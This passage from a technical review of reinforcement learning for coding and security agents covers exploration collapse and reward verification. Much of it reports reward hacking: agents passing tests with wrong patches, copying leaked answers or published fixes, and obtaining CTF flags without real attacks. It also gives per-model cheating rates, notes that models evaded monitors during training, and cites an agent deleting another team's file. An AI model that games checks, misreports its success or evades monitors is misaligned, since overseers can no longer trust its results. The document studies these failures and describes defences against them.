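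The anchor was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.0001. Suppose the original model makes a certain choice 10% of the time and the trained model never makes it. The KL divergence at that point is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$, so the penalty is about 0.00001, while advantages are often around 1. The penalty may still have an effect because it pulls in a consistent direction at every token, while much of the reward's effect is noise that averages out. It also remains active on tasks where every attempt succeeds and the reward no longer changes the model.

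*RAGEN-2* identifies this last property as a danger. In its experiments, a stronger KL penalty mainly kept the model near its starting point and did not make its reasoning depend more on the task. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Pu and colleagues used a very weak penalty and a larger model that could already solve some of its tasks and had habits worth preserving. A strong penalty would hold back learning if the original model had poor habits. Neither study tested applying the KL penalty only to groups with mixed results, which might keep the benefit and avoid the risk.

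Pu and colleagues also explain why many developers can do without a KL penalty. Developers with a large supply of new problems rarely repeat one, so the model has less opportunity to settle on a few familiar solutions. Interactive environments offer fewer tasks, so training has to return to each one many times.

### What to log besides entropy

An agent that has learned its task can have the same entropy as one that has stopped trying alternatives. Other measurements help tell them apart.

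| What the logs show | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Entropy falls while test scores rise | Normal learning |
| Entropy falls sharply while the success rate stays flat | Collapse before the agent has finished learning |
| Rewards within groups become more alike | The agent has mastered the tasks, or its attempts have become too similar |
| The number of turns per rollout jumps | The agent's strategy is breaking down |
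| Entropy rises sharply and sentences repeat | The start of an eruption |
| Entropy is steady, but the reasoning no longer matches its task | Template collapse |
| The gradient suddenly becomes much larger | A collapse that may be hard to reverse |

In several failed runs of the search agent, Verma found that the number of turns changed about 15 steps before the reward fell. The suggested alarm threshold is 1.5 times the normal number of turns, a rule of thumb based on those runs. The threshold would need adjusting for an agent whose turn limit increases during training.

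The share of groups without a learning signal can rise because more groups succeed on every attempt, which is good, or because more groups fail on every attempt, which is bad, so developers should log the two kinds separately. They should also log the difference between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities, because a mismatch can make training unstable in similar ways.

### Evidence from coding and security tasks

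Very little of this research involves agents that repair software. *RAGEN-2* includes a programming task, but the model answers it in a single turn. Pu and colleagues trained an agent on real repositories using a KL anchor, with a coefficient 100 times larger than the one they used on AppWorld. They didn't train a version without the anchor, so we can't tell how much it contributed to the agent's improvement on SWE-bench Verified, if at all.

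Verma provides the most direct evidence, from a series of failed attempts to train a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 SWE-bench tasks. The first run used plain GRPO with a reward for passing the tests and no protection against collapse. Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens.

Verma attributes this collapse to the lack of successes. That can't be the whole explanation, because plain GRPO makes no update from a group in which every attempt fails. The collapse must have come from the few groups with mixed results, or from some other fault in the training.

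Adding Clip-Cov and a KL penalty kept the next run from collapsing. After several more changes, including a lower learning rate and a limit of ten turns, the sixth version was stable for 146 steps. Its entropy declined gradually from 0.51 to 0.30, but its average reward fell from 0.196 to 0.181. Only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. The later reward functions also gave credit for activity such as running commands, but this did not lead to more repairs. Preventing collapse kept the agent exploring, but it still found too few successes to learn from.

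None of these studies trained an agent on CTFs. Normann and colleagues' security agents showed possible signs of reduced exploration. They tried familiar attacks before seeing any evidence that the attacks would work, and their success on new systems fell during long training. Overfitting could explain both without any collapse in entropy. Exploration matters for CTFs because challenge designers often look for weaknesses that standard methods miss, and an agent that has narrowed its choices to what worked in training would be least likely to find them.

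## What does a check of the final state miss?

An agent that explores widely finds more ways to solve a task and more ways to pass the check without solving it. The verifier examines only what the agent leaves behind, such as a patch or a flag, so it can reward work that doesn't solve the task or withhold the reward from work that does. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, calls these errors false positives and false negatives. Reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a leak or gap in the check, is one kind of false positive. Others happen without exploitation, for example when the tests don't cover part of the issue.

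### Why rare success makes wrong rewards worse

Suppose an agent truly solves a task in 1% of rollouts and passes by an unintended shortcut in another 2%. The verifier gives both a reward of 1, so two thirds of the behaviour that training reinforces is the shortcut. If $p$ is the rate of genuine solutions and $s$ the rate of shortcuts, the share of rewarded rollouts that use the shortcut is

$$\frac{s}{p+s}$$

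| Genuine solutions | Shortcuts | Share of rewards that go to shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 2% | 17% |
| 1% | 2% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 95% |

The same flaw in the check accounts for few of the passes on a task the agent often solves, but most of them on a task it rarely solves. Larger groups don't fix this. With 16 rollouts per group, 39% of groups contain a pass, but only 15% contain a genuine solution. With 32, 62% contain a pass and 28% a genuine solution. The large groups that Pu and colleagues recommend would produce more passing rollouts and more genuine solutions, but the ratio between them would stay the same.

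Training can also widen the gap. Suppose the agent makes a single choice between a genuine solution, which it starts out choosing 1% of the time, a shortcut, which it chooses 2% of the time, and an approach that fails. Each option has its own logit, and the average update changes that logit in proportion to the option's probability times its advantage. The genuine solution and the shortcut both pass the check, so they have the same advantage. The shortcut's logit therefore rises twice as fast at first, and its lead keeps growing. By the time 90% of the agent's attempts pass, it takes the shortcut in about 85% of attempts and solves the task in about 5%. If the two starting probabilities were swapped, it would solve the task in about 85% of attempts and take the shortcut in about 5%.

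Real agents also learn from other tasks. Practice on easier tasks can make genuine solutions more common before the agent comes to rely on the shortcut. But if a shortcut works on many tasks, as looking for a published answer does, training on each of them reinforces it.

### How often tests accept wrong repairs

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models try to write patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would pass the tests without solving the issue. The models saw the issue, the target tests and part of the reference repair. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the reference repair on the same inputs and compared the results. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference on 22.4% of the tasks. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%, averaged over three runs.

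These figures measure what a determined attacker can find, and different behaviour isn't always wrong. With the stronger attacker, only 21.8% of the tasks showed a difference on a case described in the issue.

The SWE-smith project released 5,016 trajectories used to fine-tune a coding agent, all of which had passed their tests. Rajan checked 873 of them whose patches were not identical to the reference. In 19.4% of these, the patch gave a different result from the reference on a case from the issue. A model acting as reviewer classified 60 of the 873 patches (6.9%) as wrong, and most of the other differences as harmless variations, such as in the order of results. One of the wrong patches loaded only 400 of the 589 lexers (components that split source code into tokens) that the program should have loaded.

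A second model confirmed 56 of the 60 and marked another 32 as wrong, so the estimate is 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either one's judgment is enough. No person labelled the cases. In a second public training set, R2E-Gym, the first model judged 5.4% of the patches wrong.

It is less clear how much such errors harm the trained agent. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested this with GRPO on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. According to Rajan, the difference was only 0.20 points on problems outside the training set. However, genuine solutions are probably common on such simple problems, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that an agent rarely solves.

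### Tracing a flag to its source

An agent can obtain a flag without carrying out an attack, even though flags are almost impossible to guess. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, published in August 2026, measured how often agents did this in 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges.

The method turns the record of an attempt into an ordered list of commands and responses. It finds where the flag first appears and determines whether it came from the target, an outside source or only the agent's own reasoning. A language model then looks for the first step that actually exploited the target. A flag that came from the target counts as an executed attack if it appeared after such a step, and as an undemonstrated exploit otherwise.

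Two models from different developers judged every attempt. Security researchers also judged a sample of 92 attempts without seeing the models' verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solution was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that an exploit had not been demonstrated. People examined all 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning.

| How the agent obtained the flag | Flags | Share |
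|---|---|---|
| Executed attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in its reasoning, confirmed by a person | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed on the target, with no demonstrated attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The flags in the last three rows, 16.2% of the 1,056, lack evidence that the agent solved the challenge. Their share was lowest on CTFTiny (8.6%) and highest on Cybench (31.0%). The shortcut calculation would predict the high share on Cybench, where agents found the fewest flags. But difficulty can't be the only cause. Agents often found flags on the easier InterCode-CTF, yet requiring an executed attack lowered their scores there by 29.8%, more than on any other benchmark.

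A flag check lets all of these trajectories into training. If 16.2% of the 486 trajectories in CTF-Dojo lacked support, about 79 would have trained the student models to copy a flag rather than to attack. The number could be quite different, because the 16.2% comes from other models and challenges. In reinforcement learning, an unsupported attempt would receive the same positive advantage as a real attack on the same challenge.

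A developer would have to examine the whole sequence of actions to tell whether a flag had support. Removing a few bad challenges wouldn't be enough. Only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models, and on a third of the 196 challenges where agents found a flag, some of the flags had support and others didn't, even when flags worked out by reasoning counted as supported. A keyword search of the command that revealed the flag wouldn't work either, because it raised an alarm for 28.2% of the executed attacks and 29.0% of the unsupported flags.

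Kouremetis (2026) found a higher rate in *Every Model Cheats*, a study of 22 models on 23 security tasks. Models passed 41.5% of attempts on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. The cheating included searching the internet for solutions and reading flags from the evaluation system. A strict warning reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still cheated successfully, and the warning made cheating more common in four.

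### Bugs that the designer didn't intend

An unintended solution can also be a real attack. *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (Brumley, 2026) gives examples from two contests run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, half of the hand-made challenges contained vulnerabilities that their expert designers didn't know about, although by Brumley's figure the contest design had cost $60 million. Brumley, a security professor at Carnegie Mellon University, led the winning team. In the later AI Cyber Challenge, competitors found 18 unintended vulnerabilities.

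Unintended bugs make it hard to define a correct answer. If a verifier accepts any crash, the agent can collect the reward by finding the easiest bug every time. Xiaomi's crash-matching verifier accepts only the intended bug, so the agent gets no reward for finding a different real one. A flag check accepts any route to the flag, so the agent can use an easy unintended bug and never learn the skill that the challenge was meant to teach.

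Brumley proposes asking the agent to find all the vulnerabilities in a program without telling it how many there are. The verifier runs every submitted input, groups those that trigger the same bug, and adds newly confirmed bugs to its reference list. The reward is recall (the share of listed bugs the agent found) multiplied by precision (the share of its submissions that were valid).

Suppose the list contains four bugs, and the agent submits four inputs. One triggers a known bug, one triggers a new bug and two trigger no bug. The new bug brings the list to five, so recall is 2/5, precision is 2/4 and their product is 0.2. Brumley doesn't give a complete reward formula. The method also depends on the verifier detecting when two crashes have the same cause.

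### When correct work earns nothing

Tests can also reject correct solutions, usually because they require something the task description left out. Rajan cites an audit by OpenAI in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified had this fault. The audit examined only hard tasks, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But rejecting a correct solution does the most harm on hard tasks, because an agent rarely solves them.

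If the tests in the shortcut example reject half of the genuine solutions, the rate of rewarded genuine solutions falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the shortcut's share of rewards rises from 67% to 80%. If the tests reject every genuine solution, only the shortcut earns a reward. A rejected genuine solution also receives a negative advantage (-0.58 in a group of eight with two successes), so the update discourages correct work.

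Yang and colleagues' audit of T1's training tasks also rejected tasks with hidden requirements. The language model scored each task on eight criteria and gave the most weight, 20%, to whether the instructions matched the verifier. It accepted 5,902 of the 15,000 tasks, rejected 5,847 and rated the rest borderline. Yang and colleagues then rewrote the instructions for 6,875 tasks and audited them again. Many of the problems were therefore in the instructions rather than in the tests or the environment.

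### Faults that look like failures

A fault such as a server crash can end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded, and longer attempts are more likely to hit one. If each turn carries a 0.1% risk, a fault ends 1% of ten-turn attempts and 9.5% of hundred-turn attempts. Scoring these as failures would teach the agent to finish early, even on tasks that need more work. If faults were equally likely in every attempt, they would weaken the reward signal without favouring any particular behaviour.

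In their CANOPY method, Pu and colleagues set an attempt aside only if the server reports the fault as its own. For example, the server may have stopped the attempt because a different attempt used too much memory. If the agent writes an infinite loop or exhausts its own memory, the attempt still scores 0.

The system removes these attempts before it calculates the group's mean and standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight has two successes, five genuine failures and one server crash. If the crash counts as a failure, each success gets +1.73, and the failures and the crashed attempt each get -0.58. If the system removes the crashed attempt first, each success gets +1.58, each failure gets -0.63, and the crashed attempt doesn't affect the update. Removing it after the calculation would leave its false zero in the mean.

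The server can't always correctly identify what caused a fault. If it classifies a fault the agent caused as a server fault, the agent isn't penalized. Pu and colleagues didn't record how many attempts they set aside, so they couldn't measure how excluding them affected training.

They did find that reliable servers matter a great deal. Before they stabilised the environment, training runs stopped improving at around 47% on AppWorld. Comparable runs afterwards reached 73% to 74%. That difference is larger than the effect of any single change in their ablations, but it reflects all the server improvements, not just the rule for faults. Without those improvements, a developer could easily have mistaken the plateau at 47% for a limit of the end-of-task reward.

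### Closing shortcuts before and during training

Developers can prevent many false positives by attacking their own verifiers. The benchmark *Multi-step SWE* (2026) assumes that the agent's code may be hostile. Its verifier rebuilds the program from source, runs it without access to the reward or the expected answers, and gives zero if tests fail to run. The developers also looked for remaining gaps by submitting work designed to earn the reward without completing the task.

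New tests need checking too. In one of Rajan's experiments, a language model wrote tests intended to reject known wrong patches, but 61.9% of them also rejected the reference patch. The remedy was to run each test and keep it only if it accepted the reference patch and rejected the wrong one. This produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in SWE-smith's data.

In early training, Xiaomi's agents sometimes retrieved a published repair instead of working one out. *MiMo-V2.6* describes several defences against this:

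- Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on examples in which it recognised such a shortcut, corrected its reasoning and returned to the task.
- Xiaomi removed files and later project history that could reveal the solution, and restricted network access.
- A separate "hack agent" searched the environments for remaining shortcuts. Xiaomi fixed what it found and repeated the search until the agent found no more.
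- During training, regular audits of the trajectories looked for shortcuts that the earlier search had missed.

The hack agent found many shortcuts that Xiaomi had not seen in training. It eventually failed to find any more, but that doesn't prove none remained, because a model that is still learning may discover new ones. The audits therefore examine the steps the model took as well as its final patch.

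### Comparing solutions within a group

Two patches can pass the same tests even if one carefully fixes the error and the other hides it. Xiaomi used two kinds of comparative grading to tell such patches apart.

Groupwise Reward Synthesis applies to some of the tasks that the model usually solves. Before training, an agent compares several attempts at a task and writes criteria for a good solution and for good working habits, such as checking the effects of a change. During training, a grader scores each new attempt against these criteria. The reward is

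$$R = R_{\text{test}} \cdot S_{\text{solution}} \cdot S_{\text{behaviour}}$$

A passing attempt with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 gets a reward of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and a failed attempt gets 0. Even if all 16 attempts in a group pass, their rewards can differ, which provides a learning signal that the tests alone would not.

Xiaomi uses Groupwise Advantage Redistribution for the remaining coding tasks when a group of attempts contains both passes and failures. A grader model receives all the attempts together and can inspect the code and run further tests. It ranks the passing patches by how suitable, precise and limited they are, whether they avoid side effects, and how well they fit the existing code. If it confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer, the system sets that attempt's reward to zero and recalculates the advantages.

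The grader's ranking gives each remaining pass a quality factor $f_i$ between 0 and 1. The new advantage of a passing attempt is

$$A'_i = \lambda f_i A_i, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sum_{j} A_j}{\sum_{j} f_j A_j}$$

where both sums run over the passing attempts. The factor $\lambda$ restores the total that the quality factors removed.

For example, suppose four of eight attempts pass, but the grader finds that one copied a leaked answer. Three successes remain, and without dividing by the standard deviation, each has an advantage of +0.625. If their quality factors are 1, 0.6 and 0.4, then $\lambda$ is 1.5 and their advantages become +0.94, +0.56 and +0.38. The copied solution gets -0.375, the same as the four failures. If the grader had missed the copying, it would have received +0.5. Keeping the positive total unchanged prevents the negative advantages from dominating, since their dominance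 could make entropy grow too much. In practice, Xiaomi caps $\lambda$ and then subtracts the group average again.

Grading made up 12.7% of the cost of reinforcement learning for the larger model, or about 44 cents of the estimated $3.50 per rollout. Xiaomi measured the benefit of the online redistribution by comparing two coding-only runs of the smaller model. With redistribution, the pass rate kept improving through step 52 and the number of turns stayed roughly stable. In the run without it, attempts quickly grew longer, more of them reached the length limit, and the pass rate became hard to improve.

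Separate audits found that the model trained without this grading more often hid errors, relaxed checks or added code in case a test needed it. The model trained with it wrote smaller patches that kept to the request. This is evidence that comparing solutions improves more than style, but it comes from one pair of runs. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of ranking solutions from that of cancelling rewards for copied answers. Xiaomi reports no similar test of Groupwise Reward Synthesis.

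Confirmed reward hacking stayed below 2% of trajectories in the main runs, but that figure excludes any shortcuts the grader missed. It is also an average, so even a low rate could matter if the missed shortcuts were concentrated on tasks with few genuine solutions.

### Can a model judge the work?

Using a language model as the grader can replace the verifier's errors with the model's own. Rajan had a model judge whether a new test would catch a wrong patch, then ran the tests. Of the 61 positive verdicts that could be checked, 30 were wrong. Excluding tests that rejected the reference repair, the model was still wrong in 16 of 42 cases (38%). Brumley also prefers to run the submitted attack, because models readily claim successes they haven't demonstrated.

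*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports a more favourable result. A model was very good at detecting clear cases of reward hacking in programming tasks, and extra hidden tests added little. This is an easier judgment than predicting whether a test will catch a bug, which requires the model to work out what the code will do. To notice that an agent copied an answer, the model often only has to read the record of the attempt.

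The shortcut example shows how accurate such a judge must be. If it catches 90% of the shortcuts and wrongly rejects 5% of the genuine solutions, the shortcuts' share of rewards falls from 67% to 17%. If it catches only half of the shortcuts, their share falls only to 51%. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, uses a model to look for cheating in security evaluations and treats the cheating rates it finds as lower bounds, because the model may miss cases.

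Xiaomi's design limits the damage from a bad judgment because the grader can reduce or redistribute the reward for passing attempts but can't turn a failed test into a success. The grader can still cancel a genuine success by mistake or favour a particular style. Training may also teach the agent to hide shortcuts from the grader, and Rajan cites studies in which models evaded monitors during reinforcement learning. Developers should therefore rely on tests where possible and compare a sample of the grader's other verdicts with human judgments.

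### Cheating rates in current models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, shows that finished models differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes interfering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

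The table combines rates from Gray Swan's own page and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

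These rates don't show whether training rewards are the cause, because the models also differ in their data, size and safety training, and Gray Swan didn't compare versions of one model trained with different rewards. The low rates do show that a capable agent need not cheat often, at least in these scenarios.
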